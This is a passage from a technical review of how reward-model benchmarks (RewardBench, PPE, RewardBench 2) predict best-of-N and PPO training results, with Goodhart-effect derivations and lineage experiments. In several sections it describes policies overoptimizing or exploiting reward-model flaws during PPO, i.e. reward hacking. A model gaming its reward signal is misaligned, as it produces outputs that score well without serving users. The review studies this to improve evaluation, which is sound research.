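Random label errors are also relatively mild, since they don't push every answer in one direction as a preference for headings would. In an appendix, the researchers varied the models in other ways and found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for ten models trained on increasing portions of the data than for models of different sizes trained on all of it. The ten models' accuracies may have been too similar to distinguish them.

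### Which test answers predict best

Accuracy might be most informative when the test answers come from the policy that the reward model will train. Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench answers with answers from four small models, including the policy itself, and recomputed the Spearman correlations.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench originals | 0.75 | 0.61 |
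| Llama-3-8B (the starting policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Testing reward models on the policy's own answers worked best for PPO, by a small margin, and worst for best-of-N. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank good answers correctly.

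The category of prompts used to measure accuracy also matters. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with success on mathematics, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of 0.34 or less. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and success on mathematics was only 0.15, and the best predictor of success in chat was accuracy on safety prompts (0.61). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts at once, so what the policy learns from one category can affect its responses in another.

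Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains were smaller than the variation between test sets. The researchers also tried expected calibration error, which measures how closely the confidence implied by the gap between two scores matches how often the model is right. It was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

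### Why selecting on a noisy score also selects noise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its simplest version, the regressional Goodhart effect, the score $r$ equals true quality $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$, so selecting for high $r$ also selects for high $z$, as mentioned earlier.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus noise, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The four equally likely combinations give scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. An answer with a score of 2 always has a quality of +1 and noise of +1, so half of its score comes from quality. The noise averages zero over all the answers but +1 over those selected for a score of 2.

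For the general case, let quality and noise follow normal distributions around zero with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The noise is independent, so the covariance of $r^*$ and $r$ is just $\sigma_r^2$, while the variance of $r$ is $\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the best prediction of quality from the score, a result that Wen and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues:

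$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = d\,c, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

So $d$ is the real share of a high score. It also determines accuracy. For two random answers, the difference in quality and the difference in score are normal variables with correlation $\sqrt{d}$, and the chance that two such variables have the same sign is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

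Wen and colleagues write $a$ as an integral and solve it numerically, but this closed form is equivalent, and it inverts to $d=\cos^2(\pi a)$.

Finally, for best-of-N, let $m$ be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The winning answer has an average score of $m\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$. Its average quality is $d$ times that, or $m\sigma_r\sqrt{d}$. Selecting with the gold evaluator would give $m\sigma_r$, so the tested model achieves a fraction $\sqrt{d}$ of the possible gain for any N.

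| Accuracy | Real share of the score, $d$ | Fraction of the possible gain, $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For example, with N = 16 and both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring answer has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. Selecting with the gold evaluator instead would give an average quality of 1.77.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not perfectly predict best-of-N results. If noise of this kind were the only problem, two reward models with the same accuracy would select equally good answers, and heavier selection would never make the answers worse. Instead, several pairings fell far from the predicted curve. The gold score hardly fell as N grew when the gold evaluator was the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell for nearly all the tested models when the gold evaluator was the model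 trained with 15% of labels reversed.

The errors must therefore follow some pattern, even in models that differ only by random label noise. A benchmark that counts errors cannot show whether they are concentrated in the answers most likely to be selected.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, comes from the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The first part of PPE contains 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages.

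The second part has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, drawn from five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers by the same model, so a reward model must tell apart answers from a single source, as it does in training. The researchers dropped prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

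PPE applies seven metrics in seven domains to the votes and five metrics in five domains to the checkable prompts. To find out which metrics predict the trained policy's performance, the researchers had nine public reward models score the same 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top answer became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained one policy on each resulting dataset with ordinary DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unaltered models.

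| Reward model that trained the policy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, which on this scale means it wins about 55% of their comparisons. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement.

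Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they summarised each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Of the benchmarks with checkable answers, mathematics predicted the scores best. Metrics that compared a reward model's ranking of the 20 Arena models with the voters' ranking had almost no predictive value.

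RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. A policy trained with Skywork's 27B model scored slightly lower than it had before training, although the model had beaten NVIDIA's combined model on Chat Hard and later ranked first in the competition by Luo and colleagues. RewardBench may still have been informative across a wider range of models, because the researchers deliberately chose models near the top of its leaderboard. The remaining differences there may come from fitting the benchmark's particular answers, and a correlation that holds over a wide range can vanish or reverse in a narrow one.

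PPE's own correlation is also uncertain. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 and 0.80 come from a search over dozens of combinations of metric and domain. The votes used to measure accuracy and to rank the policies also come from the same website, so its users' taste for certain styles could raise both a reward model's accuracy and its policy's rank. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the vote metrics fell slightly, while those with the correctness metrics did not change.

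Using DPO on a fixed dataset also favors accuracy as a predictor, because the reward model never scores answers from a policy that has already adapted to it, which is when overoptimization sets in. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may have different requirements.

### Benchmarks that track overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked how to build a test that does predict these effects. They worked mainly on mathematics, where correctness can replace the gold evaluator. They used 14 public reward models, of which nine are scalar models that score the whole answer and five are process reward models that score each step of a solution.

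For each reward model, they picked the best of up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues twice, once to the reward model's own scores, $g$, and once to the true quality, $f$. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves relative to the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A value of 0 means the reward model's scores rise exactly as quality does. This number tracked the results of both best-of-64 and PPO well, with $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.7 for PPO. But it takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a less demanding benchmark that would predict it. They tried 16 benchmark designs on the same 500 problems. The table shows six of them, with a 7B mathematics model as the policy.

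| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 before RLHF (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite of the human solution | GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite of the human solution | one, from a random model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles (RM-Bench's design) | 0.41 |
| Three, from random models | three, from random models; share of the nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 |
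| Three, from random models | three, from random models; all must rank correctly | 0.94 |

The mathematics part of RewardBench provides almost no evidence about overoptimization because its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can score well by distinguishing them by length. One OpenAssistant model lost much of its score when researchers rewrote the human solutions with GPT-4o. RM-Bench avoids this difference between human and machine-written solutions, but its three styles of one answer vary less than three answers by different models.

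Wen and colleagues found that the source of the answers mattered little. Their result probably differs because their reward models shared a base model and a dataset, and so had the same style biases. Public reward models differ in these biases, and a test needs varied answers to expose them.

The design that best predicted $\gamma$ was not the best at predicting the policy's performance. The strict rule in the last row predicted best-of-N results well, but the share of correct pairs was a better predictor for PPO. One design's correlation with $\gamma$ was close to 0.9, but its correlation with PPO results was only 0.74, while other designs exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues conclude that $\gamma$ is useful for checking a benchmark but shouldn't become the goal of its design.

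Their approach also worked for code, with nine scalar models and best-of-16. For safety, results were unstable, and RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with policy quality. A later benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), tests reward models on individual users' preferences and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

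### The same ranking at different speeds

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

Take a policy that writes three answers, each a third of the time, and two reward models that rank them identically. A basic policy-gradient step raises the log-weight of each answer by the step size times its probability times its score minus the average score. With a step size of 3, one step gives:

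| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, wide model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability after one step | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Scores, narrow model | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Probability after one step | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.0% |

Both models have 100% accuracy and would choose the same answer in best-of-N, but the best answer gains 17 percentage points with one and less than 1 with the other.

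Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores across answers that the starting policy is likely to write. For simplified policies, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores a single good answer far above the rest.

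Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 25 would make the two models identical in this example. In practice, the policy learns from a small sample of answers, and Razin and colleagues argue that multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in that sample. In their preliminary tests, larger scales did not change the trends. GRPO's rescaling would give both models the same advantages, but the theory doesn't include it.

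The main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold evaluator and Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, as the starting policy. The researchers trained five Bradley-Terry models on pairs drawn in different proportions from the policy's own answers and the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was the gold evaluator with its scores compressed but their ranking unchanged. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with the REINFORCE variant described earlier.

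| Reward signal | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed gold evaluator | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one of the trained models even beat training on the gold evaluator. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

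The negative sign comes partly from including a model built to be accurate and slow, and the correlations are based on only a handful of training runs. Speed also doesn't measure final quality. With longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner than those from the gold evaluator and could reverse.

A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The least accurate one had the widest spread, and its own score rose the most, but without a matching rise in the gold score. There may therefore be no single ranking of reward models that holds for all policies. One possible reason is the shared lineage of policy and reward model. The RewardBench 2 experiments examine this, and they also include PPO runs in which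 the reward models gave similar results.

### Errors that do not matter, and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, including Razin, 2026) classifies individual reward errors by their effect on training. An error does little harm if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training doesn't make such answers more likely.

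Some reward model errors speed up training. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer worth 0 in 45% of cases, an adequate one worth 0.5 in 50%, and an excellent one worth 1 in 5%, for an average of 0.30. The training push on each answer is its frequency times the gap between its score and the average. With correct scores, the push is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 for the adequate answer and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for the excellent one, so training moves mostly towards the adequate answer. If the reward model mistakenly scores the adequate answer 0, the average drops to 0.05 and the pushes become −0.025 and +0.048, so only the excellent answer gains. A benchmark would count the tie between the bad and adequate answers as an error.

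Assuming a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stall near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. They then design versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each wrong ranking does. These usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, although some correlations remained weak. Computing the new measures requires knowing which policy the reward model will train, and a public leaderboard lacks that information.

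### The designs behind these correlations

The reward models that trained policies or selected answers in the four main experiments all put out numbers.

| Experiment | Reward models | How they improved a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | ten Bradley-Terry scalar models, one base | best-of-1,280, PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | nine public scalar models, 7B to 340B | DPO on fixed answers |
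| Kim and colleagues | nine scalar and five process models, all public | best-of-64, PPO |
| Razin and colleagues | five Bradley-Terry models, one squeezed gold evaluator, four public scalar models | REINFORCE variant |

Frick and colleagues also ran large language models as judges on their benchmark. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the human votes, slightly more than the 66.6% for the best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B. The wording of the judge's instructions had a large effect. On the checkable prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one set of instructions and 59% with another. The researchers did not train policies with these judges, so the correlation of 0.77 does not show whether a judge's accuracy would predict how well a trained policy performs.

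For generative reward models, accuracy may relate differently to the trained policy, because a judge that only names a winner has no spread of scores in Razin's sense until someone converts its verdicts into numbers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a reward model in the way it will be used, with best-of-N scores for selection and separate measures for reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) shows that generative models need such tests, since two judges with similar benchmark scores trained policies that went in opposite directions.

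## RewardBench 2: choosing answers and training a policy

RewardBench 2 is the harder successor to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues, who presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026, also used some of the reward models they had scored both to pick answers and to train a policy with PPO. The benchmark scores predicted how well the models did at picking answers, but were poor predictors of the results of PPO training.

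### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The researchers checked them against 20 common language model tests and made sure none overlapped.

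| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | accurate | contain false claims, often deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | correct | incorrect, such as calling a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse |
| Safety | 450 | declines, fully or partly, a request that a model should not simply meet | comply |
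| Focus | 495 | addresses the question | answer a neighbouring question |
| Ties | 102 | several equally good answers | plainly wrong ones |

Two language models had to agree on each Factuality label, which removed about 30% of the items. In the instruction domain, small programs check the constraints, and a single model writes all four answers so that their general quality is similar. People checked every Math and Safety item. In Safety, the right answer always declines in some way, so a reward model that favours refusal everywhere is not penalised for it. The first RewardBench avoided this weakness.

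Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is harder than ranking it above one. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) measured both on the same items, excluding the Ties category. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork preferred the right answer in 95.0% of pairs but ranked it above all three wrong answers on only 87.6% of prompts. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

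Ties uses prompts with several right answers, such as one that asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven. The score combines two tests: whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "violet" 1.1 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the right answers are 0.9 apart while violet is only 0.2 above brown. A policy trained with these scores would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet. A model that scores the three answers 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 passes both tests. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes neither result, so Ties cannot detect the narrow overall spread that slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

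The overall score averages the six domains equally. One Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### Scalar models and judges on the same items

The table compares models from 2024 and 2025. The first two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and the others from Malik and colleagues.

| Model | Design | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
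|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B | generative, with rubrics | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general model as judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | general model as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
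| Malik and colleagues' 70B model | scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | general model as judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

Skywork's model leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7 points on average, including 12 on Focus and 19 on Factuality. Gemini leads on Math by only 3.5 points, or about six items.

Much of the Focus gap between designs probably comes from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 Bradley-Terry models, varying the base model, the preference data and the training settings. Starting from the same 8B base, a model trained on the Tulu 3 preference data scored 71.3 on Focus, and one trained on an older Skywork dataset scored 93.7. The Tulu model did better on Factuality, scoring 74.3 to the Skywork model's 62.9. Training on both datasets gave the best average for every base model.

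Math scores depended more on the base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, slightly above the 70B Llama model. The base model's earlier training also mattered: reward models trained on the same data averaged 64.9 when built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 when built on its chat version.

Data also largely explains the score of Skywork's newer model. Liu and colleagues trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, which they had filtered with human labels and language-model judges. An experimental version that added some 14 million discarded pairs, with the preferences reversed, reached 86.5. An ensemble of the judges used for labelling scored 83.2. The scalar model has thus learned much of the generative judges' ability, and it scores an answer in a single pass. The ensemble still did better on JudgeBench, at 87.8 against 80.0, where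 reasoning through a problem helps most.

### Two ways to ask a judge

Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting a general language model to act as a judge. In the ranking setup, it sees all four answers and picks the best. In the rating setup, it sees one answer at a time and scores each from 1 to 10.

Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several answers the same rating. If the right answer and one wrong answer tie for the highest rating, the judge gets half a point. If all four answers tie, it gets a quarter, the same as guessing. They reported whichever setup worked better for each judge, which helps the judges a little because the choice was based on the test itself. Their own scalar models had a similar advantage, since the published rows show the best training run for each combination of base model and data.

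The wording and parsing of a judge's prompt may matter as much as the judge's ability. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4 on Math, 28 points below the smaller Flash model, and this gap is unlikely to reflect their mathematical skill. The hosting companies' content filters may also have blocked some Safety items.

None of these comparisons is matched. The general models had no special training as judges, their makers do not disclose their size, and the scalar models had learned from up to 26 million preferences. Nandakishore's comparison was slightly closer to matched because it ran every model on the same items with the same rules for shortening long text. The Skywork model scored 87.6, a Qwen3-32B judge 73.2 and a Qwen3-8B judge 67.5. The Qwen judges had to answer without reasoning and also had no training as judges. Across five benchmarks, the 8B judge changed its decision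 on 21.9% of items when the order of the answers changed, compared with 0.2% for the scalar model.

A judge can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. The next section describes a rescoring of this benchmark meant to detect such cases.

### Scores from 2026

Some newer judges use tools and written criteria. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge instructions and a store of resources, including checklists, reference answers and a sandbox for running Python code. The judge selects resources that fit the prompt, records evidence for each criterion and then reaches a verdict. Chen and colleagues report that this method beat ordinary judges on reward benchmarks, in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning.

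Scalar models remain competitive, though. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) trains a judge's rubrics, and the judge averages 87.2 over three benchmarks, against 90.3 for a scalar model from Skywork. The differences are larger within individual domains. On the precise instructions of RewardBench 2, the judge scores 81.9 and the Skywork model 64.1. This is plausible, because a judge can check a constraint such as "no letter u" against the text step by step. But on Safety, the judge scores 72.4 and the Skywork model 96.7, a gap the paper attributes to Skywork's safety training data.

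A judge can lose a skill without much change in its average score. In *VERA* (2026), adapting an 8B judge to new data without a safety objective lowered its Safety score from 81.4 to 50.4, but its average only from 66.9 to 65.2.

The Ties domain makes many of the newer averages hard to compare. As *VERA* notes, its published score depends on margins between scores, which a judge that only picks an answer does not provide. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), whose judges only choose the best of four answers, leaves Ties out and averages the other five domains. Without Ties, the average of Skywork's smallest V2 model rises from 61.3 to 66.7, while GPT-4.1's falls from 72.3 to 69.7. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better unless the researchers scored both in the same way.

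### Picking the best of sixteen answers

To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open chat model built on Llama 3.1 and trained to follow instructions, but not yet trained on preferences. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for every prompt, and the researchers graded the selected answers as if they were the chat model's only ones.

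The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result of the answers the reward models picked. Factuality was the most informative domain. Math scores predicted results well in both mathematics and code. Focus and Ties predicted less, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The setup helped produce the strong correlation. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The researchers also tried using stronger chat models to generate the answers, but rejected them because too many of the 16 answers were already right, so the choice among them mattered less. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to choosing among a fairly weak model's answers, where a good reward model can help most.

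### Seventeen reward models in PPO

Running the benchmark takes about eight minutes for an 8B reward model. A single PPO run took two days on 16 processors, so researchers want to be able to use a benchmark instead. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model separately with 17 of their own Bradley-Terry reward models, using prompts from the Tulu preference data. They averaged each policy's results over nine tasks, some of which were also used in the selection test.

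The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table shows its score after training, alongside the reward models' benchmark scores. PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has separate scores for human votes and checkable answers.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, votes | PPE, checkable | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 65.9–69.1 | 59.5–63.5 | 57.5–61.6 | 76.2–85.9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
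| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 33.1–56.4 | 36.2–62.2 | 40.0–54.5 | 21.9–67.9 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 70.1–71.2 | 63.2–63.5 | 63.7–64.6 | 88.6–89.3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 66.1–67.3 | 61.0–61.1 | 59.3–59.5 | 87.1–88.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned directly from the same preferences, scored 60.3, so PPO seems to level off near that score with any reasonable reward model. Ivison and colleagues had already found the same flattening in PPO.

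The three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score at or near the top of every benchmark in the table and select the best answers. But they are among the worst for training, improving the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. None of the benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, predicted this.

Across all 17 models, published RewardBench 2 scores correlate at about 0.92 with the best-of-16 results and 0.72 with the PPO results. Excluding the three models with reversed preferences lowers these correlations to about 0.66 and −0.72. The benchmark can help identify a broken reward model, but among the usable ones in this experiment, higher scores tended to go with worse policies. For the five models in the last two rows, the best-of-16 order matches the benchmark order, and the policy order is exactly the reverse.

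### The effect of lineage alone

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch in lineage or training prompts. Some of their runs are nearly matched, because the reward models used the same learning rate and a single pass over the data. The table gives both runs where two shared a recipe.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
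|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the Tulu data held fixed, changing the base model to Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score by about 10 points but lowered the policy's score by 3 to 4. Changing only the data, from Tulu to Skywork, lowered the policy's score by 1 to 2 points. The choice of base model therefore affected the policy more than the choice of data, even though both bases started as the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model and differ only in their later training.

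Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a base model from the same lineage as the policy, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Why selection and training differ

In best-of-16, the reward model chooses among answers the starting policy has already written, while in PPO the policy adapts to the reward model. During PPO, the policy can therefore learn to regularly exploit a flaw in the reward model that rarely affects the choice among 16 ordinary answers.

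One such flaw may be a bias toward answers from a reward model's own base model family. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different bases rank them. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based or Qwen-based ones did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

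In best-of-16, all the answers come from Tulu, so this preference can hardly affect which one is chosen. In PPO, a Llama-based reward model might reward the policy for sounding more like Llama, even if it becomes no more helpful. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by checking whether the policies' wording became more like Llama's.

Score spread is another possible cause, since it may differ between bases and the KL penalty had a fixed weight of 0.05. The researchers reran the runs that had gone badly, using a weight of 0.0325, and found the same gap in results, which makes this explanation less likely. But the two weights are close together, and the researchers did not put the scores on a common scale.

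A simpler explanation for the flat results across the nine matched models is that the researchers reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over several settings. If a policy improved and then got worse because it had learned to exploit its reward model, the reported score shows only the improvement. Two reward models that differ in how soon they fail would look the same.

### Other policies and other lineages

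The lineage effect appeared in one policy, and two other experiments fit it poorly. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy and a Qwen 2.5 7B policy with four Skywork reward models and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena Hard).

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
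| 2024 Llama-based model, 8B | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 Gemma-based model, 27B | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3-based model, 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama-based model, 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, the benchmark ranked the four reward models in the same order as the results of training with them. Training with the V2 Llama-based reward model produced the best Qwen policy, ahead of the Qwen-based reward model, while training with the older Llama-based model made the Llama policy worse than before. The V2 Llama model led the Qwen model by 2.7 points on the Llama policy and 2.1 on the Qwen policy, which suggests that a reward model doesn't gain a large advantage from sharing a lineage with the policy.

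The comparison does not rule out a lineage effect, because the Qwen-based reward model is half the size of the Llama-based one. The training prompts also came from the pool of preference data used for the V2 models, so those models had the kind of prompt match that helped in Malik and colleagues' experiment. With only four reward models, the right order could also arise by chance.

The diffusion experiment by Wang and colleagues, which also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, is evidence against the benchmark's value, however. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score, at 66.5, but produced the weakest of the three policies. The diffusion model scored 65.6 and the original scalar model 62.9. All three reward models descend from Llama 3, an earlier release than the Llama 3.1 model that Tulu is built on, yet each raised the policy's MT-Bench score by 12 points or more.

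The three experiments also used different measures. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used chat benchmarks with language models as judges, where scores can rise because of a change in style even if mathematics and factual accuracy stay the same. A mismatched reward model might therefore improve a policy's conversational style without raising the nine-task average.

Malik and colleagues could not test distant lineages because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers. All 17 of their reward models therefore use the Tulu policy's tokenizer, and all are Bradley-Terry scalar models. They compared generative judges with scalar models on the benchmark but did not train a policy with a judge, so the ceiling near 60 and the lineage effect have not been shown for generative reward models.

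## Two generative models with equal accuracy and different trained policies

In *R-Align*, published in February 2026, researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University trained the same starting policy with two generative reward models of almost equal accuracy. One policy kept improving, while the quality of the other collapsed. The researchers attributed the difference to the reasons the reward models wrote for their judgments, and then trained new reward models to give sounder reasons.

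### RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B

RRM-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model made for judging. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes its training. The developers started from a Qwen model that had learned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained it by GRPO on a large mixture of preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Qwen3-14B is a general chat model without special training as a judge.

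| Accuracy | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

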